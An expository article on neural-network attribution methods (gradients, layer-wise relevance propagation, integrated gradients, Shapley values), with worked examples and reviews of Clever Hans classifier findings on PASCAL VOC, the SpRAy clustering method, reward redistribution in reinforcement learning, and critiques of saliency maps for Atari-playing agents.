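# Attribution methods for finding dataset bias and for assigning credit in reinforcement learning

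## What attributions are, and the two problems they are used on

Attribution methods explain one output of a trained model by dividing it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the moves of a game. Each part gets a number, called its attribution or relevance score, that represents how much it counted towards the output. For images, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap in the shape of the original picture, with each part coloured by its score.

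The best-known attribution methods for neural networks appeared between 2013 and 2017, when the networks had become very accurate but nobody could tell from their weights why they produced a given output. Researchers have since used attribution scores to find dataset bias and to assign credit in reinforcement learning. A classifier may give correct answers because of a watermark or hospital tag that happens to correlate with the correct label in its training data, and a heatmap can show that the scores are concentrated on the tag. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. When a reward arrives long after the actions that led to it, an attribution method can divide the reward among those actions.

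How much each part contributed is less definite than both uses assume. Respected methods can each divide the same output of the same tiny network into shares that add up exactly, yet disagree about whether an input raised or lowered the output.

### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much an input counted" can mean how much the output changes per unit of that input, or how much of the output came from it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a toy model of savings. Two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, grow into a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. Someone with a spare dollar should put it into $x_2$, which returns nearly ten times as much per dollar. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, $x_1$ would have contributed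 more to the total, with 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars coming from $x_1$ and 10,000 from $x_2$.

Sensitivity analysis scores an input by how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. This score is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. Here the slopes are 1.05 and 10. Contribution analysis scores an input by its share of the actual output, which gives 105,000 and 10,000.

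Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write the sensitivity score in a common form as the squared slope:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at the input and has no fixed relation to the function's value there. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity identifies what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

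Someone hunting for a watermark, or dividing up a reward, mostly wants the contribution. (Sensitivity has its own uses: it is the right tool for finding the smallest change that fools a classifier.)

### The formulas

If the scores are shares, they have to be shares of some total. Completeness is the property that they add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at a reference input $x'$, the baseline:

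$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The literature on layer-wise relevance propagation calls completeness "conservation", and the literature on sharing costs and gains calls it "efficiency". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness is desirable because it gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Without it, we can say only that a score of 0.3 is larger than a score of 0.2. The baseline need not be a single input. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with baselines drawn at random, the scores add up to the output minus the mean baseline output.

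**Gradient times input** is the simplest contribution score:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is weight times value, as in the savings example. Montavon and colleagues show that it is also complete, relative to the output itself, for networks built from rectified linear units without biases. A rectified linear unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. Without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, and the products of slope and input add up to the output. Biases break this equality because part of the output then comes from constants that don't belong to any input.

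**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the output. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for what unit $i$ supplies to unit $j$, and $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ for the total including the bias $b_j$. The basic rule is

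$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

There is no baseline here, so the total relevance is $f(x)$ itself. At each unit $j$, a fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance goes to the bias, so the input scores add up to $f(x)$ only when the biases' shares are included.

The basic rule has a practical flaw, which is that the scores explode when $z_j$ is close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to stop this:

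$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The constant swallows some relevance too, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large $\varepsilon$ swallows all of it. Another remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately, with adjustable weights on each. At one extreme of that family stands the positive-only rule, which Montavon and colleagues write for hidden layers with non-negative activations:

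$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Here $w^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero. As long as each unit has some positive contribution, the scores add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule as the default for hidden layers and report that it was more stable than a mixed rule on GoogleNet, a deep image classifier.

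Gradient times input and basic LRP are equivalent for networks of rectified linear units, although they look unrelated. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that LRP reduces to gradient times input when every activation is piecewise linear and the calculation includes the biases. Ancona and colleagues derive the same equivalence for the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$. If the two methods produce matching heatmaps for such a network, the match follows from the algebra and should not raise anyone's confidence in either heatmap.

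**Integrated gradients** (IG) comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Instead of taking the slope at the input alone, it averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, whether or not the model has bias terms. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$, and they recommend checking the total each time.

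IG requires choosing a baseline. For images, the usual choice is a black picture, because it contains no objects and scores near zero for every class. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero for every black pixel, so black lettering in the corner of a photograph would receive no credit, however heavily the classifier relied on it.

**The Shapley value** comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. Then average over all $n!$ orders in which one could have made the switches:

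$$R_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(x_{B(i)\cup\{i\}}\big) - f\big(x_{B(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, $B(i)$ holds the inputs that come before $i$ in that order, and $x_B$ is the input with the members of $B$ at their actual values and everything else at the baseline. In each order the changes sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the Shapley value is complete relative to the baseline, as IG is. Computing it exactly is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has $10{,}000!$ orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspect that pictures with only some pixels switched from the baseline, which are unlike anything in the training data, may produce artifacts of their own.

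### One network, several answers

A network with two inputs is enough to set these methods against one another. Let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the hidden units take the values $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is 5.

Near this input both units are active, so the network behaves like $3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is $(3, -1)$, and gradient times input gives $(6, -1)$.

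Basic LRP starts from the output of 5, of which $h_1$ supplied 3 and $h_2$ supplied 2. The inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ contributed 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so they receive 2 and 1 from its relevance of 3. They contributed $+2$ and $-1$ to $h_2$, for a total of 1, so $x_1$ receives $2/1 \times 2 = 4$ and $x_2$ receives $-1/1 \times 2 = -2$ from its relevance of 2. The sums are 6 for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, as the equivalence requires. IG from a zero baseline also gives $(6, -1)$, because the slopes are $(3, -1)$ all along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$.

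The positive-only rule treats $h_1$ the same way. But at $h_2$ it ignores the negative weight on $x_2$ and assigns all the relevance of 2 to $x_1$. The result is $(4, 1)$.

Computing the Shapley value requires the output with each input switched on alone: $f(2, 0) = 6$ and $f(0, 1) = 1$. If $x_1$ is switched on first, it adds 6 and $x_2$ then subtracts 1. If $x_2$ is switched on first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

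| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | The scores are complete relative to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 | nothing; they are slopes |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 5 | the output, if there are no biases |
| Basic LRP | 6 | −1 | 5 | the output, less the share of the biases |
| Positive-only LRP | 4 | 1 | 5 | the output |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | 5 | the output minus the baseline output |
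| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | the output minus the baseline output |

The input $x_2$ counts as evidence against the output under basic LRP and IG, as evidence for it under the positive-only rule, and as neutral under the Shapley value. Each method's attributions sum to the full 5.

The effect of $x_2$ depends on whether $x_1$ is present. On its own, $x_2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but with $x_1$ present it lowers the output from 6 to 5. One number cannot record both effects. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare can assign scores that add up, for every possible group of inputs, to the effect of removing that group. One score per input gives too few numbers to describe how the inputs interact.

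The positive-only answer deserves some extra suspicion because the rule cannot produce a negative score from a positive output. For any network with a positive output, it would have found that $x_2$ did no harm. Ancona and colleagues object to the related method of deep Taylor decomposition for the same reason, and find that inputs in their own image and text tasks do contain negative evidence.

The scores also depend on the baseline. IG from $(1, 1)$, where the output is 2, gives $(3, 0)$. These scores sum to only 3, the difference in output from the baseline, and $x_2$ gets 0 because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. A large epsilon causes leakage in LRP. With $\varepsilon = 1$ at both layers, the LRP scores shrink to about $(2.92, -0.21)$, so nearly half of the original 5 is lost.

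Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation does little to narrow the choice of attribution. They give a deliberately bad rule for a linear classifier, which divides the output among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Applied to $3x_1 - x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, it gives roughly $(4.29, 0.71)$. These attributions also sum to 5, but the rule makes every input appear to support whatever the classifier concluded.

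Sundararajan and colleagues try to narrow the field with further axioms. One is that an input which has no effect on the function must get zero. Another is implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however differently someone wired them. Some versions of LRP fail here. Take

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

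which are the same function. At $(3, 1)$ both give 1. An LRP rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs absorb its share, returns $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first and $(2, -1)$ for the second. (The basic rule, with the bias counted, returns $(3, -1)$ for both, so the complaint does not touch every member of the family.)

Even the axioms do not identify a single best method. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, IG from a zero baseline attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

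### When the slope is zero

A different failure appears when a function goes flat. Consider

$$f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

which extends a one-input example of Sundararajan and colleagues. It works like an alarm that either of two signals can trip: the output is 0 at $(0, 0)$ and 1 at $(1, 0)$, at $(0, 1)$ and at $(1, 1)$.

At $(1, 1)$ the inner unit is off, and a small change to either input doesn't change the output, so the gradient and gradient times input are both $(0, 0)$. IG does better because the first half of the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ crosses the sloping part of the function. The slope for each input is 1 over that half and 0 over the rest, so each input gets 0.5. The Shapley value is also 0.5 for each input.

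The output of 1 is the sum of a bias of 1 and a hidden unit's contribution of 0, so basic LRP assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to the inputs. Strictly speaking, no relevance is lost, but the heatmap is blank. The basic rule cannot step over the flat region here because it is equivalent to gradient times input, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as a method that does step over such regions.

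Removing one input at a time works no better, because the alarm still sounds when only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ is removed. The same problem can affect intervention tests, which check an attribution by adding, removing or altering a feature and watching the output. If a photograph contains both a real horse and a watermark, and either would be enough for the classifier, then erasing the watermark doesn't change the output, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the watermark.

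### A classifier that passes its test set

People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, a portion of the data held back from training. This works if the test set resembles the data the classifier will be used on later, but it can't reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. Suppose many photographs of one class carry the same tag, which has nothing to do with the class. The link between tag and label is then a spurious correlation, and the tag is an artifact. A classifier that learns to rely on the tag will do well in training and just as well on the test set, where the tag is equally common, but it will make errors on photographs from other sources.

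*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes such a case, a horse classifier that depended on a source tag, and names the whole class of models after a real horse. Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, and in the early 1900s he answered sums in public by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose book on the case came out in English in 1911, found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it, and Hans stopped on that cue. His answers were right and there was no fraud, but he could not do arithmetic.

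A Clever Hans predictor likewise gives right answers by relying on an artifact. More of the usual questions would never have exposed the horse, because the cue was always present, and a bigger test set from the same source does not expose the classifier either. Pfungst got his result by removing the cue. That requires suspecting the cue first, and a collection of ten thousand photographs contains many possible cues.

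A complete decomposition is an attractive way to find out what a classifier used, because it divides the output into shares that can be added up over any part of the image. Montavon and colleagues describe earlier work by Lapuschkin's group that measured how much a model relied on context by pooling relevance separately over the box around the object and the rest of the picture. If the output is 5 and the scores in the bottom left corner add up to 4, an auditor has a reason to suspect that corner and an estimate of how much it contributed. Adding up slopes would not give such an estimate. But as with the two-input network, a different rule that is equally complete might have given the corner a different score, or even one with the opposite sign.

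### An agent paid only at the end

In reinforcement learning the thing to be divided is a reward. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment answers with a new state and a reward, which may be zero. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. (Many systems discount later rewards; with episodes of limited length one can leave that out.) Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return. Much of it goes through the Q-value, the return to be expected from this point onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy:

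$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big]$$

An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. In chess, for example, the reward (a win, draw or loss) comes after the last move, but the move that decided the game may have come forty moves earlier. The two standard ways of estimating Q-values both struggle with credit assignment, for different reasons.

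Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate by means of the next one:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \eta\,\big[r_{t+1} + Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the correction. Imagine an episode of 100 steps with a single reward at the end, all estimates starting at zero, and updates made as the agent goes along. After the first episode only the estimate for the last action has moved. After the second, the one before it has moved as well. The agent has to repeat the same route 100 times before the news reaches its first action, and until then the early estimates are simply wrong, or in statistical terms biased. Variants that look several steps ahead or back speed this up, but their performance depends heavily on how far they look.

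Monte Carlo learning skips the chain and averages the returns of whole episodes. Its estimates don't have that bias, but they include the noise of everything that happened after the action, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the delay. If one opening move wins 51% of games and another wins 50%, the agent would have to play about 20,000 games with each before the expected gap is twice its standard error, because each game gives one bit of information about dozens of moves.

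Attribution offers a way around both problems. One trains a return predictor, a model that takes a finished episode as input and predicts its return, and then divides the prediction among the steps. Each step's share becomes its reward, which the agent receives immediately. Because the episode is already over, the predictor doesn't have to average over possible futures, and the hard part becomes an ordinary prediction task, which neural networks do well.

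Completeness matters here because if the new rewards in every episode add up to the old return, every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies remain the best. This property is called return equivalence, and it holds even if the return is divided badly among the steps. If the new rewards did not add up to the old return, a worse policy could score higher than a better one.

The guarantee still has gaps. The shares add up to the predicted return, minus the prediction at the baseline if the method uses one. If the predictor expects 0.8 and the agent earned 1, another rule has to assign the remaining 0.2. Return equivalence also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Rewarding the same two actions with $(6, -1)$ or $(4, 1)$ gives a total of 5 either way, but in the short run the first split teaches the agent to avoid the second action, while the second split teaches it to repeat it.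 A person looking at a heatmap may notice an odd score, but a training loop applies it unchanged thousands of times.

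## The horse classifier that read a source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that was a standard test for image classifiers for several years. Every photograph has labels for the objects in it, from twenty classes such as "horse", "boat" and "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well, and found that one relied on a source tag, a small copyright notice in the corner of some of the horse photographs.

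### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The Fisher vector classifier, the older kind of system, describes many small patches of a photograph by the edges in them, then summarises how those patches deviate from 256 typical patch types. This summary is the Fisher vector, and a separate linear classifier for each class turns it into a score. The system makes eight summaries per photograph: one for the whole picture, three for strips of it and four for its quarters. This lets a linear classifier put weight on what appears in one area, such as the bottom left quarter.

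For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues took a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC images.

They measured the Fisher vector classifier and the network by average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph of a class above every other photograph. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% and the network 81.60%. Over all twenty classes, they averaged 59.99% and 72.12%, and on sheep they scored 49.58% and 74.04%. The scores alone don't explain why the weaker classifier was so good at horses.

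In LRP heatmaps of a tagged photograph, the network's relevance lay mostly on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated on the tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the data and found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online archive of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues trace the discovery to an earlier paper by the same group, Bach, Montavon and colleagues' *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015).

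The two heatmaps came from different LRP rules, so they are not strictly comparable. For the Fisher vectors, the group used the epsilon rule, then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. For the network, they weighted positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1. Because the choice of rule can change the sign of a score, the rules could in principle account for some of the contrast between the heatmaps.

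*Analyzing Classifiers* also runs a general check on the Fisher vector heatmaps. It replaces regions of a photograph with random content, starting with the most relevant region, and tracks the classifier's score. The score fell faster than when regions were replaced in random order, which is reassuring, though random order is an easy baseline to beat.

### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

A bright corner in a heatmap suggests that the classifier used the tag, but doesn't show whether it could have recognized the horse without it. To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow.

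| Picture | Source tag | Does the Fisher vector classifier detect a horse? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Present | Yes |
| Horse | Cut out | No |
| Sports car on a meadow | Absent | No |
| Sports car on a meadow | Pasted in | Yes |

The car picture without the tag is a control that rules out the meadow as the reason for the mistake. The network provides a second control. Its output for the horse photograph was nearly the same without the tag, so the editing had not spoiled the picture. In the Fisher vector heatmap, the relevance in the corner vanished with the tag, while the rest stayed the same.

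The edits show that the tag was necessary in one picture and sufficient in the other, which no heatmap could have established. But they don't show how many horse photographs the classifier would miss without their tags. About four in five horse photographs have no tag, so a classifier that looked only for the tag could not have reached 80%. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the model relied "mainly" on the tag, but this can only be true of the tagged photographs.

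On the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the tagged horse photographs than of the untagged ones, whereas the tag made little difference to the network. This is modest evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Tagged photographs come from one archive and may be easier to classify for other reasons, but then the network should have found more of them too.

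The researchers expect the Fisher vector classifier to fail on horses outside the benchmark. The edited pictures make this forecast reasonable but don't confirm it.

Besides the horse tag, the classifier also used water as a shortcut for recognizing boats. It scored 70.88% on boats, close to the network's 77.20%, and its heatmaps put most of the relevance on the water. Boats and people that blocked the view of the water received negative scores. Given a shipwreck on dry land, the classifier predicted "aeroplane", while the network's heatmap still had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck.

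Both papers put a number on this reliance on context by comparing the relevance per pixel outside and inside the box around the object:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive relevance outside the box}}{\text{mean positive relevance inside the box}}$$

The network had a much lower $\mu$ for most classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the Fisher vector classifier's higher values to its separate summaries for parts of the picture and to a small, uniform training set. They attribute the network's lower values to its earlier training on ImageNet, which has many kinds of cats and horse-like animals. The network had also learned an artifact of its own, so these results don't show that deep networks avoid artifacts.

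### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

To find the tag by eye, somebody had to look through individual heatmaps and notice a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group similar heatmaps automatically, so a person has to inspect only a few groups.

SpRAy starts with the LRP heatmap of every photograph of one class. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance within each cell. Every heatmap is now a list of 400 numbers, and two heatmaps are close to each other if their relevance lies in the same places. (Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave much the same results.)

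Next, SpRAy builds a similarity graph in which each heatmap is a point linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of photographs. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. If the classifier uses several distinct strategies, the graph should form clumps with few links between them.

To count the clumps, SpRAy computes the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

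$$L = D - W, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

Here $W$ holds the links and $D$ the number of links at each point. The reason this works is easiest to see by giving every heatmap $i$ some number $v_i$ and computing

$$v^{\top} L\, v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. In a connected graph, this means all heatmaps must have the same number. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, and $L$ has two eigenvalues of zero. In general, $L$ has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has separate pieces.

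Take six heatmaps that form two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. Real groups are rarely so clean. Add one link between the triangles and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero now, but the largest jump still comes after the second. This jump is the eigengap, and SpRAy uses it to suggest the number of clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a version of $L$ that corrects for the number of links at each point, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

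A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. An optional step uses t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to place similar heatmaps near each other on a map. The groups on the map matched the clusters well. But Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the map from the same similarity graph as the clusters, so the match is not independent evidence that the clusters are real.

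The last step is for a person to look at the clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues had gaps after the third and after the fourth, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format photograph

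SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance is. Two of the clusters are about the same tag, presumably because the tag ends up in a slightly different place on the grid when the photograph has a different shape. A human has to recognise that both clusters are about the same tag and that the tag has nothing to do with horses, so the claim that SpRAy summarises the strategies "without any human interaction" is too strong.

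By the paper's own account, manual inspection had already found the tag, although *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, where Lapuschkin worked, credits SpRAy with the discovery. SpRAy would still have pointed to the right class. When the twenty classes were ranked by the small eigenvalues of their Fisher vector heatmaps, "horse" came first and "boat" second. Clustering the raw images would not have exposed the tag, because the horse photographs formed one big group, as did the network's heatmaps of them. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy would not have helped either, since it singles out birds, dogs and sheep.

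### The padding artifact

SpRAy also revealed an artifact that nobody had found before, which is a better test of the method. In its analysis of the network's heatmaps for "aeroplane", there were unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the clusters and found a small one in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture, away from the aeroplane.

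The cause was a routine step in preparing the images. The network accepts only square inputs, so the group had scaled each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. An aeroplane in flight usually has sky above and below it, so the strips were smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes. Members of the group had earlier looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and missed this.

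They tested the idea by making the photographs square in other ways. They mirrored the image content, cropped the picture, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random uniform colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least.

That result alone is weak evidence, because the network had never seen borders of random noise and might have performed badly on any input that strange. A stronger test used the roughly 4,700 photographs without an aeroplane label. Uniform strips of a fitting colour raised their "aeroplane" scores, while borders with more structure lowered them. The uniform strips also had a stronger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected if the network had learned this from pictures of sky.

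These tests are broader than the horse edits because they cover whole classes of photographs, but they show a weaker effect. Uniform borders raise the score, but the network still recognises aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes, and its $\mu$ for this class was low. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms. Fraunhofer HHI's page lists similar discoveries in ImageNet and in ISIC 2019, a collection of medical images.

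### Heatmaps of agents that play Atari games

The same paper applies LRP to neural networks that play Atari video games. These agents receive the last four frames and predict a Q-value for each possible action, and LRP divides the highest Q-value among the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-only rule in the upper layers, so the heatmaps cannot show evidence against an action. Most of the screen is black, and black pixels have the value zero, so a rule that depends on pixel values would give them no relevance. In the lowest layer the group therefore used a rule that divides relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. This blurs the heatmaps somewhat, because each unit in that layer spreads its relevance over 8 by 8 pixels regardless of what they show.

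In *Video Pinball* the trained agent outscored human players without using the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty. First it sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the left side and bounced it through another passage for as long as it could. The heatmaps showed relevance on the ball and the passages but none on the flippers. During the first phase, they also showed relevance on a row of icons that fills up as the ball goes through the passage.

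The agent's actions alone show that it plays by nudging. The heatmaps suggest that it also uses the icons to track its progress, but the evidence for this is thinner. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer it from the relevance on the icons and from the agent's change of sides after the fourth pass. The natural test would be to change the icons early and see whether the agent moves left too soon.

*Breakout* gave them a chance to measure how relevance shifts during training. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick that breaks scores points. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel at one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and breaks many bricks without coming back down. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, the group computed

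$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{total relevance in the frame}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}$$

so that $r = 1$ means average relevance per pixel. They trained six networks and saved each one 200 times. They then scored all the saved versions on the same frames from an expert game, since a beginner would rarely produce a tunnel to look at.

Relevance on the ball rose first, followed by relevance on the paddle. Relevance on the tunnel increased after about 40 to 50 of the 200 stages and levelled off around the 80th. A smaller network, which returned only three balls in four, never developed much relevance on the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues see the "unfolding of strategic behavior" in these curves, but they point out a gap in the strategy. Late in a game, the agent sometimes lost the ball and then failed to serve a new one. It kept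 pressing "right" with the paddle already against the wall, and only an occasional random action could free it.

When the group repeated the measurement with sensitivity analysis, the tunnel received no weight at any stage, and the highest scores lay around the ball instead of on it. They count this in favour of LRP, and they may be right, since the slopes that sensitivity analysis computes don't measure contributions. But the result also means that the heatmap evidence for the tunnel depends on the choice of method.

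### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested readings of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps, the usual term for heatmaps in work on game-playing agents, to make claims about agents. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, and 40 of them offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three came with any further experiment. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that an agent in an underwater game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The survey did not include Lapuschkin and colleagues' paper.

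Atrey and colleagues ask for claims that an experiment can refute. Each claim should say that a certain object is salient, that this means the agent has learned a certain representation, and that the representation leads to a certain behaviour. They then change the state of the game and check whether the saliency changes accordingly. They do this in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object and the game draws the new frame. Blurring or masking pixels, by contrast, can produce pictures that the game would never show.

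They used a different learning algorithm for their agents than Lapuschkin and colleagues did, and three kinds of map instead of LRP. One relies on gradients, one blurs small regions, and one masks whole objects.

Atrey and colleagues first tested the popular idea that the agent in *Breakout* aims for the tunnel. In one frame the saliency map was bright at the tunnel, and if the idea is right, the bright spot should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the saliency at the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the right, it strengthened. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. They conclude that the saliency depended on the location at least as much as on the tunnel.

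In *Amidar*, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. To test whether the agent used the score to track its place on its route, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed number to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. For maps made by masking objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

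Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the p-values in their appendix show that only the correlation for the frozen score is insignificant. The correlations are still weak, and even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. It seems more important that the agent did worse when the score was wrong, so the maps had pointed to something that affected play. But they did not show how much it mattered under each change or what the agent used it for.

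The third experiment tested the impression that enemies in *Amidar* become more salient as they come closer, as if the agent were watching out for them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking map showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies by hand, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. The blurring map gave the impression some support, since nearer enemies tended to be more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed the relation, and only weakly.

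Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to be tested by other experiments. Their argument is strong against claims about what an agent understands or intends, but weaker against the maps themselves. They assume that an agent that had learned about tunnels would treat a tunnel the same way in any position. An agent that had only ever dug on one side might have learned a tactic that works only there, and an accurate map would then change when the tunnel moved. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured relevance only for tunnels in the outermost columns, so their curves are compatible with such a narrow tactic and don't fully support their claims about strategy and planning.

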